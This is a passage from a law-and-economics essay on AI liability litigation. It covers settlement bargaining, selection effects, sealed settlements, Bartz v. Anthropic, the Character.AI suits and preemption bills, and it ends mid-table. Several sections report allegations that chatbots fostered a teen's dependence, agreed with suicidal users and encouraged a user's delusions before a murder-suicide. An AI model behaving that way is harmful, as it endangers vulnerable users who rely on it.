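The settlement price therefore depends on trial costs as well as on the injury. If the parties split the difference, they settle at $5.5 million. A developer that files enough motions to raise the claimant's costs by $2 million lowers her minimum to $2 million. If the motions also cost the developer $2 million, its maximum rises to $9 million and the midpoint stays the same. Raising the other side's costs gets a party a better price only if its own costs rise by less. But if neither the claimant nor her lawyer can pay for a trial, she has no real alternative to settling and may accept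 even a very small offer.

### When later claims depend on the first one

Suppose that losing this case would also add $100,000 to the cost of each of 200 later claims, or $20 million in total. The developer thinks it has a 40% chance of losing, so the expected extra cost is $8 million, and the most it would pay to settle rises from $7 million to $15 million.

In some cases a public trial would do the damage whatever the verdict, by showing embarrassing internal documents to the lawyers of 200 other claimants. The developer should then count the whole $20 million, which raises its maximum to $27 million. The claimant's minimum is still $4 million, because she gains nothing from the later cases. But if her lawyer understands what the developer fears, she may get much more than her own claim is worth, with part of the money paying for avoiding a trial.

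A developer can also have a reason to prefer trial. Suppose a loss would add $100,000 to each later claim and a win would take $100,000 off. The developer expects to win 60% of the time, so the possible saving is worth $12 million. The most it will pay to settle therefore falls from $15 million to $3 million, which is less than the claimant will accept, and the case goes to trial.

Some companies go further and fight every case to discourage others, as cigarette makers did for decades. The strategy works best against claims that would cost the claimant more to take to trial than she could expect to win. Suppose a claimant has an even chance of winning $1 million, and a trial would cost her $600,000. She would lose $100,000 on average at trial, so she would sue only in the hope of a settlement. If the developer would spend $1 million on the trial, fighting would cost it $1.5 million on average,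 while a settlement midway between her expected loss and its expected cost would be $700,000. Fighting therefore costs the developer an extra $800,000, and it saves $700,000 for each later claimant who gives up. The strategy pays if each fight discourages slightly more than one later claim on average.

Coordinated proceedings weaken this threat. If sharing the work cuts the claimant's trial costs to $300,000, a trial is worth $200,000 to her, so she can go to trial despite the threat. Where the threat works, it discourages claimants whether or not the developer was careless, so it reduces *e*, the share of losses the developer pays for, without making anyone safer.

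### Why tried cases are a poor sample

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein used the bargaining model to explain why trials are a misleading guide to other disputes. Claims against a developer can be lined up from weakest to strongest, with a mark at the point where a court would start finding for the claimant. Each side estimates where a claim lies, with some error. If the claim is very weak or very strong, a modest error hardly matters, and the two sides roughly agree on the claimant's chance of winning. Near the mark, the same error could lead the claimant to put her chance at 80% while the developer puts it at 30%.

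With the costs in the first example, the two sides will settle unless their estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points. Nearly all the cases that reach trial will therefore be close ones. Close cases fall on either side of the legal standard about equally often, so claimants should win about half of them.

The prediction that claimants will win about half of trials barely depends on the law. If a state adopted strict liability for chatbots, many weak claims would become strong and settlement payments would rise. But the parties would settle those claims too, and a different set of close cases would go to trial, with claimants again winning about half. A 50% win rate can therefore occur whether the law compensates almost every victim or very few.

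Priest and Klein assumed that both sides are equally good at estimating the outcome, have the same amount at stake and settle whenever there is an amount they would both prefer to a trial. Even then, the claimants' win rate approaches 50% only as estimates become more accurate and trials become rarer. They recognized that unequal stakes would change the result. A developer worried about 200 later claims will pay to settle doubtful cases and go to trial mainly in cases it is very likely to win, so claimants should win fewer than half of trials.

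The tests show that 50% is a poor description of plaintiffs' win rates at trial in general. *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report by Langton and Cohen, found that plaintiffs won 56% of civil trials overall. They won 64% of car accident trials but only about 23% of medical malpractice trials and 20% of trials over defective products other than asbestos. *Testing the Selection Effect* (Eisenberg, 1990) also found win rates far from 50% in many types of federal case.

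But the broader idea of selection has held up better. Joel Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates with plaintiff win rates across groups of cases and found a relationship that fits the theory. Unequal stakes would also produce roughly the low plaintiff win rates seen in malpractice and defective product cases, since a doctor has a reputation to lose and a manufacturer has other customers.

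Unequal information could produce them too. A developer that has seen its own test results knows better than the claimant which claims are strong. It can accept reasonable offers in those cases and take the others to trial. Steven Shavell proved in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that, once one side has private information, the theory no longer predicts a particular win rate. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee are more optimistic about using trial data. Their *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) shows that, under several standard models, a change in the law should still move the win rate in the expected direction, because selection is only partial.

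If OpenAI wins most of its first chatbot trials, those wins will be weak evidence about the claims it settled. The settlement amounts would be more informative, but they are much harder to find.

### How many cases settle

In *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers (2009) used court records from two federal districts to estimate how many cases settle. Their estimates were 71.6% for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania and 57.8% for the Northern District of Georgia, both below the figure of more than 90% that lawyers often cite. Rates ranged from 87.2% for tort cases in the Pennsylvania district to 27.3% for claims in the Georgia district that officials had violated someone's constitutional rights.

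The 90% figure probably comes from counting every case without a trial as a settlement. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) reports that trials fell from 11.5% of concluded federal civil cases in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. But judges ended many of the cases that never reached trial by dismissal or summary judgment, which usually left the claimant with nothing.

The rate for torts is high enough to matter for discipline. The example in which *e* was 0.1 assumed that half of claims, by value, led to a payment. At 87%, *e* would be about 0.17. AI claims will probably do worse for now, because most of the Pennsylvania tort cases did not depend on unsettled questions such as whether a chatbot is a product.

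### Confidential settlements and sealed files

A settlement is normally a private contract that neither side files with the court, so the parties can agree to keep the sum secret without asking a judge. But sealing part of the court file requires a judge's order. During discovery, judges also sign protective orders that forbid the claimant's lawyers from sharing the company's documents.

Robert Timothy Reagan and colleagues searched 288,846 civil cases for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, and found 1,270 with a sealed settlement agreement, or about one in 227 (*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, 2004). In 97% of those cases, the public could still read the complaint. But most confidential agreements never enter a court file, so the study could not count them. A complaint also contains only what the claimant knew or suspected before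 discovery.

*How Judges Added to the Grim Toll of Opioids* (2019), a Reuters investigation by Benjamin Lesser and colleagues, examined the sealing of evidence in the 115 largest product-defect proceedings that federal courts had consolidated over about 20 years. Judges had sealed information relevant to public health and safety in about half of them. Those proceedings covered nearly 250,000 individual suits over deaths and injuries. In 85% of the proceedings with such sealing, the judges gave no explanation.

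The journalists also describe West Virginia's suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. A state judge allowed the company to file evidence about its marketing under seal, and Purdue settled in 2004 for $10 million. Other states' lawyers and the public did not see that evidence for years, and nobody can say how many deaths earlier publicity would have prevented.

Secrecy also changes the settlement price. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum (1999) modeled this in *Hush Money*, where an early claimant can demand extra payment for keeping quiet because publicity would help later claimants. In the earlier example, the developer would pay later claimants $20 million more if its documents came out. It might therefore settle with the first family for $12 million with a promise of silence, instead of $5.5 million without one. The family would gain $6.5 million, the developer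 would save $13.5 million overall, and later claimants would lose $20 million. Anyone who knew only about the first settlement would think the developer had paid generously, even though secrecy had reduced its incentive to be careful.

There are decent reasons for confidentiality. Parents may not want strangers to read their dead child's conversations or know how much money they received, and companies have real trade secrets. In *Confidentiality, Protective Orders, and Public Access to the Courts* (1991), Arthur Miller argued that judges already had enough power to protect the public and that requiring openness would make discovery more contentious. Some settlements would also fail if the company couldn't pay for confidentiality.

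However, a rule can protect families' privacy without hiding dangers. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act restricts court orders and agreements that conceal a "public hazard", but it does not require every settlement sum to be public. Applying it to a chatbot would still take some argument over what the hazard is.

### The case against settlement, and its critics

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made the best-known case against settling in *Against Settlement* (1984). He thought reformers were wrong to treat settlement as a cheaper way to reach roughly the same result as a trial. A poorer party may have less information for predicting the outcome, may need money at once, and may be unable to finance the trial. All of these lower the settlement price. Suppose the claimant in the first example would wait three years for a trial and needs money so badly that she discounts future payments at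 20% a year. Her expected $5 million is then worth about $2.9 million today. After $1 million in costs, she would accept about $1.9 million instead of $4 million.

Fiss also doubted that the people who consent to a settlement always have authority to speak for everyone it affects, such as the members of a large group. He argued that a judge who has not decided who was right has little basis for supervising the parties afterward. Most broadly, he thought the purpose of courts was for public officials to interpret the law and bring reality closer to its values, and that a settlement might bring peace without justice. If a suit against a developer settled, the public would not get a finding on whether the company took reasonable care.

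Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that people do not usually get justice from the government, and that parties can sometimes achieve it themselves. Carrie Menkel-Meadow raised a more practical objection in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995). A family that sues over a death did not volunteer to produce a public ruling, and if it refuses a good offer, it could spend years in litigation and end up with nothing. She also pointed out that settlements can include things a court could not order, such as an apology or a change in how a company works.

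Galanter and Mia Cahill (1994) took a position between these in "Most Cases Settle". They found little support for sweeping claims that settlements are better or worse than judgments, because both vary so much. Richer and more experienced parties also have an advantage at trial, so abolishing settlement would not remove the inequality that worried Fiss.

Fiss mainly had large public disputes in mind, such as school desegregation, and his argument is weaker for an ordinary injury case where the law is already clear. It is much stronger for the first chatbot cases, where the rules are unclear and thousands of other people could use a ruling. The critics are still right that it is unfair to make a bereaved family give up settlement money to get that ruling. A state attorney general or a donor-funded group is in a better position to turn down the money, though neither is obliged to.

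### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest AI settlement so far concerned copyright rather than injury. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) summarizes Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the case. He ruled that training language models on the authors' books and scanning print books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. But downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, at least on the evidence he had then.

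Alsup had scheduled a trial for December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for the piracy. The authors did not have to prove lost sales, because copyright law sets damages per work. The award for each work could range from $200 for innocent infringement to $150,000 for willful infringement. The final class covered 482,460 works, so the total could have been from $96 million to $72 billion. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) mentions potential damages in the hundreds of billions, which would have been possible only if many more of the 7 million pirated copies had counted.

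The parties agreed on terms on August 25, 2025, about two months after the ruling. They had already exchanged hundreds of thousands of pages and taken dozens of depositions. Anthropic had also asked an appeals court to review the decision to allow a class action, so both sides could still lose a lot. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,100 for each work on the list. That is roughly four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement and about 2% of the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement.

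Anthropic must also destroy its copies of the works from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to change or delete any model. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected requests for model deletion, a licensing scheme and credit for sources in Claude's answers because they went beyond the scope of the settlement. She noted Anthropic's statement that it had not used the pirated datasets to train any model it released commercially.

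Authors released only claims about past copying. They can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did on or after the day the parties agreed on terms, including any further piracy. The release is narrower than a defendant would normally like.

#### Approval and payment

Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) reports that some authors objected to the deal, calling the payments a "pittance" and the lawyers' fees far too high. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several objections were still sealed in April 2026, after the judge had ordered the clerk to unseal them.

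Martínez-Olguín granted final approval on July 20, 2026. She thought the objectors underestimated the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. By April, people had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, a very high rate for a class action, and valid opt-out requests covered 1,802 works. The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then for $187.5 million. She awarded them $101.6 million, 3.75 times the value of their time at their usual hourly rates.

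*Status Report* (2026), by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the firms that led the case, says the only timely appeals concern fees. Edelson, which represents the Raines, and another firm filed one of them, objecting to their exclusion from the award. These appeals do not delay payments to authors.

Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion by August 2026. The lawyers expected the first round of payments to be $2,203.56 per claimed work, and the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled it for the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors began receiving money that week. The remaining $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that came sooner. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the company's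 stock market listing in November brought the deadline forward, which would make the money due by late December.

After the remaining legal fees, the last installment should add roughly $930 per work before interest. Many authors must share the total with a publisher, usually equally. Strauss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that Bloomsbury expected about $21 million for its half of the payments on 14,087 titles.

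#### The sum against Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic was a much smaller company when it agreed to the deal. The table uses revenue figures from Nolan's report on the third quarter of 2026 and from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $1.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | 125% |
| Third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to the deal | $1.4 billion | 107%, or about 14 weeks' revenue |
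| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 9%, or about eight days' revenue |

The payment schedule made this difference especially valuable to Anthropic, which paid only $300 million in 2025, when its business was still using up cash. It paid the next $750 million in July and August 2026, when that was about four days' revenue. A family that settles for installments from a fast-growing developer gives it the same advantage, even if the developer pays interest.

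### Character.AI and Google

Much less is public about the first settlements over deaths and injuries that families blame on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. She included Google because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. Other families brought similar suits.

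In January 2026, court filings showed that the companies had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They agreed about eight months after the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, and about ten months before her planned trial. As a result, no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the judge's early rulings.

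The families' complaints and those rulings are still public. The January filings did not disclose the sums, how Character.AI and Google would divide them, or whether insurers would pay part. They also did not disclose whether the families had agreed to stay silent or the companies had agreed to change anything, though Character.AI had already announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats. Courts usually have to approve a settlement of a child's claim, but approval doesn't always make the terms public.

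The secrecy probably affects developers and claimants unequally. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law represented Garcia and now represent families suing OpenAI. Their lawyers know what the earlier cases settled for, even if they can't tell anyone. OpenAI and families with other lawyers have to estimate the amounts, and those families may accept too little.

### Deterrent or cost of doing business

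The $1.5 billion settlement equals only eight days' revenue, but it is more useful to compare it with the cost of obeying the law, because a developer's wealth does not determine whether a precaution is worth its cost. Even spread over all 7 million pirated copies, the settlement comes to about $214 a copy, far more than most books cost.

If Anthropic could have bought and scanned each book for $30, the whole library would have cost $210 million. At that price, a company choosing between piracy and purchase should buy the books if it sees more than a 14% chance of a $1.5 billion bill. After *Bartz*, a developer planning to download pirated books on the same scale would be foolish to put the chance below 14%. Some authors who opted out are still suing separately, and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* describes an ongoing suit by music publishers over songs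 they say came from pirate sites.

The calculation leaves out the time it would take to buy 7 million books. At Anthropic's 2026 revenue, getting to market about eight days sooner would bring in $1.5 billion, though much less in profit. It is unclear whether piracy saved Anthropic any time, because the company says the pirated datasets never went into a commercial model.

The settlement therefore looks like a real deterrent to piracy but almost none to training on books without permission, which Anthropic can keep doing if it buys its copies. Its deputy general counsel overstated the fair-use ruling's reach in telling Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that it "remains the law today". Other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. But settling did spare Anthropic the risk that the plaintiffs would persuade an appeals court to reverse it.

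Injury suits lack most of what made *Bartz* so expensive. No statute sets minimum damages for a death that a chatbot contributed to. The *Bartz* plaintiffs could use Anthropic's own files to prove what it had copied, while each family has to prove that a conversation caused an injury. One list of books could support nearly half a million claims at once, but injury claims usually have to proceed one by one. The *Bartz* settlement is good evidence that private suits can make one practice more expensive than the lawful alternative, but it would be a mistake to expect similar sums for people harmed by chatbots.

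Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the Character.AI settlements. If the companies paid five families $5 million each, the $25 million total would be about 26 minutes of revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet, but a serious expense for a startup. Even if the real figure leaked, outsiders would have to compare it with what Character.AI loses by keeping teenagers off its main product. That loss could easily exceed $25 million. If it did, the settlements alone would not have justified the change, and the company would have needed other reasons, such as the prospect of many more suits, pressure from regulators or bad publicity.

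## How companies and claimants shape the rules themselves

By settling with Megan Garcia, Character.AI and Google avoided both a trial and a possible federal appeals court ruling on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama would have had to follow that ruling. For a company that expects many more suits, such a ruling can matter more than the money in any one case. Galanter called acting on this interest "playing for rules".

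### Choosing which cases become law

Suppose a developer faces ten claims over the same model. In three of them, the victim is a child and the transcripts are appalling. The developer settles those first, before a judge has issued an opinion in any of them. In another, an adult ignored repeated warnings, and the link between the chat and the injury is weak. The developer refuses to settle that one and moves to dismiss it, arguing that it owed no duty. If it wins, its lawyers can cite the judge's written opinion in the other six.

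One trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges, so the developer also wants a ruling from an appeals court, which the trial courts below must follow. It can defend its win on appeal and still settle if the appellate judges sound hostile at the hearing. If it loses a trial, it can pay the judgment rather than risk an appellate ruling that makes the bad result law for a whole state. If the courts seem unlikely to give it the rule it wants, it can ask a legislature to enact it.

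The rules on appeals give claimants some help. When a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, the defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE explains on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A claimant can appeal immediately if the judge dismisses the whole case. Early appeals therefore mostly concern cases that claimants lost, and claimants' lawyers can choose which of those losses to challenge.

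Losing one case can also hurt a developer in later ones. Under a doctrine called collateral estoppel, a judge can hold a party to a finding from an earlier suit. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a driver found liable for injuring another motorist. The motorist's passenger may then be able to rely on that finding instead of proving fault again. Similarly, a finding that a model had a defective design could help the next family that sues. A finding in the developer's favor would not bind that family, because it took no part in the first case.

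Claimants' lawyers also try to choose their cases, and a firm with many clients would like the strongest case to go first. But the client decides whether to settle. If a developer offers her $12 million, her lawyer can't make her refuse it to try to win a better rule for other claimants.

### What the economic models predict

In the late 1970s, economists began modeling how litigants affect legal rules, and Paul Rubin's first model was fairly optimistic. Suppose courts do not hold developers liable for a certain kind of injury, and an $8 million precaution would prevent $20 million in such injuries. If one organization represented all the future victims, it would gain $20 million from a change in the rule, while the developer would lose only $8 million, so the organization would have the stronger reason to keep bringing cases until a court changed the rule. Litigation could therefore push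 the law toward efficient rules, meaning those that keep total costs low, even if judges never thought about economics.

The argument requires both sides to have a lasting interest in the rule. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) gives car insurance as an example, because the same company may insure the injured driver in one case and the careless driver in another. When only one side has a lasting interest, the model predicts that precedent will come to favor that side, whether or not the result is efficient. Rubin's example is pollution in nineteenth-century England. A factory had more to gain from being allowed to pollute than any one neighbor had from stopping it, and nuisance law shifted in the factories' favor.

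A frontier developer is in much the same position as the factory. It would spend up to $8 million to keep the rule that suits it, while the people its chatbot will injure next year can't pay for litigation now because they don't yet know they will be injured. A law firm with many clients can partly stand in for these future victims, but its interests differ from theirs because it earns fees when a developer pays for injuries and nothing when a precaution prevents them.

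In William Landes and Richard Posner's model in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), each ruling that applies a rule makes later courts more likely to follow it, so a failed challenge can strengthen the rule. Rubin infers that a party facing a well-established rule will stop fighting it in court and lobby for a statute instead. The model also gives claimants a reason not to bring weak cases early. If courts rejected several arguments that chatbots are products, later families could be worse off than if nobody had sued.

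Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi (1993) studied a defendant that faces two similar claimants in turn. As Marco and Walsh (2006) describe the model in *Bargaining in the shadow of precedent*, everyone learns more from the first ruling about how a court would decide the second case. Winning or losing the first trial therefore affects the defendant's later costs, and it bargains with those costs in mind. The model predicts that it will settle claims it expects to lose and take to trial those it expects to win.

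The bargaining example from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. The damages were $10 million, and a trial would cost the claimant $1 million and the developer $3 million. A loss would add $100,000 to each of 200 later claims, and a win would take the same amount off. Suppose both sides agree that the claimant's chance of winning is *q*. In millions of dollars, she will accept anything above 10*q* − 1. The developer will pay up to

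10*q* + 3 + 20*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 50*q* − 17

This is less than her minimum whenever *q* is below 0.4. Claims with less than a 10% chance of winning are not worth taking to trial, so claims between 10% and 40% are tried and stronger ones settle. If claims are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, claimants would win 55% of them if a court decided every one. But they win only 25% of the claims that courts actually decide. Judges would then write three opinions for the developer for every one against it, even though most claims were good.

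Marco and Walsh themselves doubt that unequal stakes matter this much. They model a patent holder with many customers that could lose its patent by suing one of them. The patent holder has far more at stake than the customer, but part of that stake is the royalties it already collects. Once the model includes those royalties, unequal stakes have little effect on how often the parties go to trial or who wins. They suggest that the result extends to other defendants who can reduce their exposure before a dispute. It probably does not fully apply to a death blamed on a chatbot, because the family never negotiated with the developer and had no income from the developer to protect.

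*Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton 2005) shows that precedent can also become one-sided without anyone trying to influence it. A developer usually knows whether it was careless, while the claimant often doesn't. Careless developers tend to settle, while careful ones are more willing to fight and usually win. Judges therefore see a disproportionate number of careful defendants and come to approve of their conduct in written opinions. The bias would run the other way if claimants were better informed than developers.

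Hylton's version threatens discipline less, because careless developers still pay. However, courts rarely get to explain what those developers did wrong. Other developers could learn more about what the law requires from an opinion describing inadequate safety testing, but not from a confidential settlement.

### The Family and Medical Leave Act

Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, looked for this pattern in the judicial opinions that interpreted the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 in its early years, when judges had little else to guide them. The act gives many American workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a serious illness or a new child. Employers won most of the published rulings, though many employees may have got money or their jobs back through settlements that produced no opinion.

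Procedure partly explains this. When an employer wins a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment, the judge usually writes an opinion explaining why the employee has no case. When the employee defeats the motion, the case continues, and the employer has a good reason to settle. If the employee wins at trial, the jury gives a verdict without reasons. Employees can therefore win settlements and verdicts without adding much to the written law.

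Suppose 100 employees sue under the same statute. Their employers settle with the 60 who have the strongest claims and ask judges to reject the other 40. The judges reject 30 and publish an opinion in each case. They let the other ten continue, publishing opinions in only five, and all ten settle. Of the 100 employees, 70 receive money. But a lawyer who looks up the statute finds 35 opinions, and employers won in 30 of them, or 86%.

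Albiston calls this the paradox of "losing by winning". She also argues that early opinions can influence later ones, since judges interpreting a new statute look at how others have read it. An employee with a good claim may then settle for less because the published cases make the claim look weak.

Her study is good evidence that the published record is one-sided, but it can't show how much of the imbalance employers caused deliberately. Employees may have brought many weak claims, or judges may have read the statute narrowly. Hylton's account would also explain the pattern without any strategic behavior. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how strong the settled claims were, and settled cases rarely leave enough evidence to tell.

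Avraham and Rosen-Zvi's *The Problem of Biased Precedents* proposes a way to make claimants less dependent on settling. A charity, interest group or state agency that wants a ruling would insure the claimant at no charge. One version would cover the judgment she can expect from a court, and the other would cover a settlement offer she turns down.

The second version could be expensive. Suppose a claimant has an even chance of winning $10 million and the developer offers her $12 million to avoid a ruling. A group that guaranteed her $12 million would pay all of it if she lost and $2 million if she won, or $7 million on average, before any trial costs. Insuring only her expected judgment of $5 million would be cheaper, but it would give her no reason to turn down the $12 million. The idea is therefore more practical when the developer hasn't yet raised its offer much above the ordinary value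 of the claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google. It was the first prominent ruling on a death linked to a chatbot.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the case. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", a qualification that reports of the order often omit. She left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument again with more evidence. The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

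Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of products liability where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expression. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Conway also held that the company had a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

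Garcia's claims against Google survived too. One theory was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product by contributing the underlying model. If other courts accept this theory, a frontier developer could be liable for a chatbot that another company builds on its model. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because she did not think the company's alleged conduct was outrageous enough.

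Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, strongly disagrees with the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he says that words strung together are plainly speech, whoever the speaker is. He also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the chatbot says. Goldman is persuasive about speech, but the distinction between design and content looks more workable for some defects than for others. A court can judge a missing age check without reading any conversations, though Goldman argues that requiring age checks would raise constitutional problems of its own. It could hardly judge a chatbot's tendency to agree with suicidal users without reading what the chatbot said.

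#### What the order is worth to later claimants

No other judge has to follow Conway's order, even in the same courthouse, and Florida's courts have the final say on Florida tort law. The order was also preliminary, and the parties settled before they could test Garcia's allegations at trial.

Lawyers can still cite the order as an example of how a judge reasoned. Goldman notes that a federal court in Illinois had ruled the other way in *Angelilli v. Activision*, where it rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. A judge hearing a chatbot case can follow whichever reasoning seems better.

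There is little sign so far that later judges have relied heavily on *Garcia*. The San Francisco court was still hearing arguments in December 2026 about whether ChatGPT is a product, and Conway's order can't settle that question under California law. The order has probably had more effect on lawyers. Goldman predicted they would treat it as "a green light to bring more cases", and Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called it a clear signal to other companies. Seven families sued OpenAI with the Project's help less than six months later, although the order was surely not their only reason.

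The settlement fits the theory of playing for rules reasonably well, because it kept an appeals court from turning an early loss into binding law. But if Goldman is right that the order was badly reasoned, the companies might have won on appeal and gained a valuable precedent. They may have settled to avoid a painful trial. Settling also left the order in place. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a party who settles after losing ordinarily cannot have an appeals court erase the judgment, because precedents belong to the public as well as to the parties.

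#### The murder-suicide ruling

On April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue its federal suit against OpenAI. People could easily read too much into this early win, because he decided only whether two courts could hear cases about the same deaths, not whether the claims were valid. OpenAI had relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, under which a federal court sometimes steps aside for a similar case in state court. The Answer San Diego reports that Seeborg treated the doctrine as a guideline rather than a command. He also rejected the argument that the family was shopping for a favorable court or trying to collect damages twice.

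Seeborg reasoned that the two suits raise different questions. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Soelberg to kill his mother, and the federal case concerns whether it encouraged him to kill himself. A court could answer yes to one and no to the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its answers are protected speech, or whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty.

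The ruling still matters because it makes the contest over rules harder for OpenAI to control. When one judge hears the cases, a developer can concentrate on one set of arguments and settle the cases that worry it most. But the state proceeding, the Soelberg case, the Florida shooting cases and the Tumbler Ridge cases are all open, so any of several judges could write the first important opinion against OpenAI. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to settle with many claimants who have different lawyers. The states would be harder to settle with, because an attorney general may want a ruling more than money.

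OpenAI's denial of any duty in the shooting cases is closer to what the models predict. The argument is one of its strongest, and if OpenAI wins, it can cite those rulings in cases with quite different facts. But any competent defendant would make the same argument to get rid of an expensive suit, so the argument alone is weak evidence of a long-term plan to shape the rules.

### Statutes that limit suits

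A company with a lasting interest in the law can spend money on lobbying as well as litigation, and Rubin expects it to choose whichever pays better. A statute can settle in months a question that might take the courts a decade, and it can end thousands of potential claims at once.

Federal preemption is the most sweeping possibility. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and nearly all tort claims against AI developers arise under state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from the bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order cannot by itself abolish a negligence claim. Congress had still passed no general preemption law by August 2026,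 when Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal AI law so far. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) discusses the response. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said part of the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

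The wording of a preemption clause can determine whether injured people can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a statute that barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices. The Court held that tort duties counted as requirements, so patients could not sue over the design of devices that federal regulators had specifically approved. A bill that appears to block only state regulation can therefore block lawsuits too. Congress can prevent this with a clause that preserves ordinary lawsuits, though courts have sometimes blocked particular claims despite such a clause.

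Some state bills would limit liability more directly. Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if the developer had published the required safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. California SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have given developers a defense in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their model.

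These bills give developers something in return for safety work, which could be a sensible trade if the required work is demanding. The Illinois bill requires much less than it gives. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with a judgment for 100 deaths, and the protection would cover a developer that had been careless but not reckless. In the condition for buying a precaution, *e* would fall close to zero for the harms where *L* is largest.

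Other legislators want to make suing easier. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to non-users of the model. It covered conduct by the AI that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The bill did not pass that year. It would have helped someone in Vandana Joshi's position only if a court treated ChatGPT's answers to the gunman as such conduct.

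Congress is divided over whether to impose a duty of care for children's online safety. Axios reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing features that increase minors' engagement, while the KIDS Act, which the House passed, leaves that duty out. If the final law includes the duty, a family could cite a breach as evidence of negligence in its own tort claim, even if only officials can enforce the law.

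### Who can enforce the AI laws already in force

Many new AI laws are of little use to private claimants because they contain no private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over a breach. The table lists some prominent examples.

| Law | What it mainly covers | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
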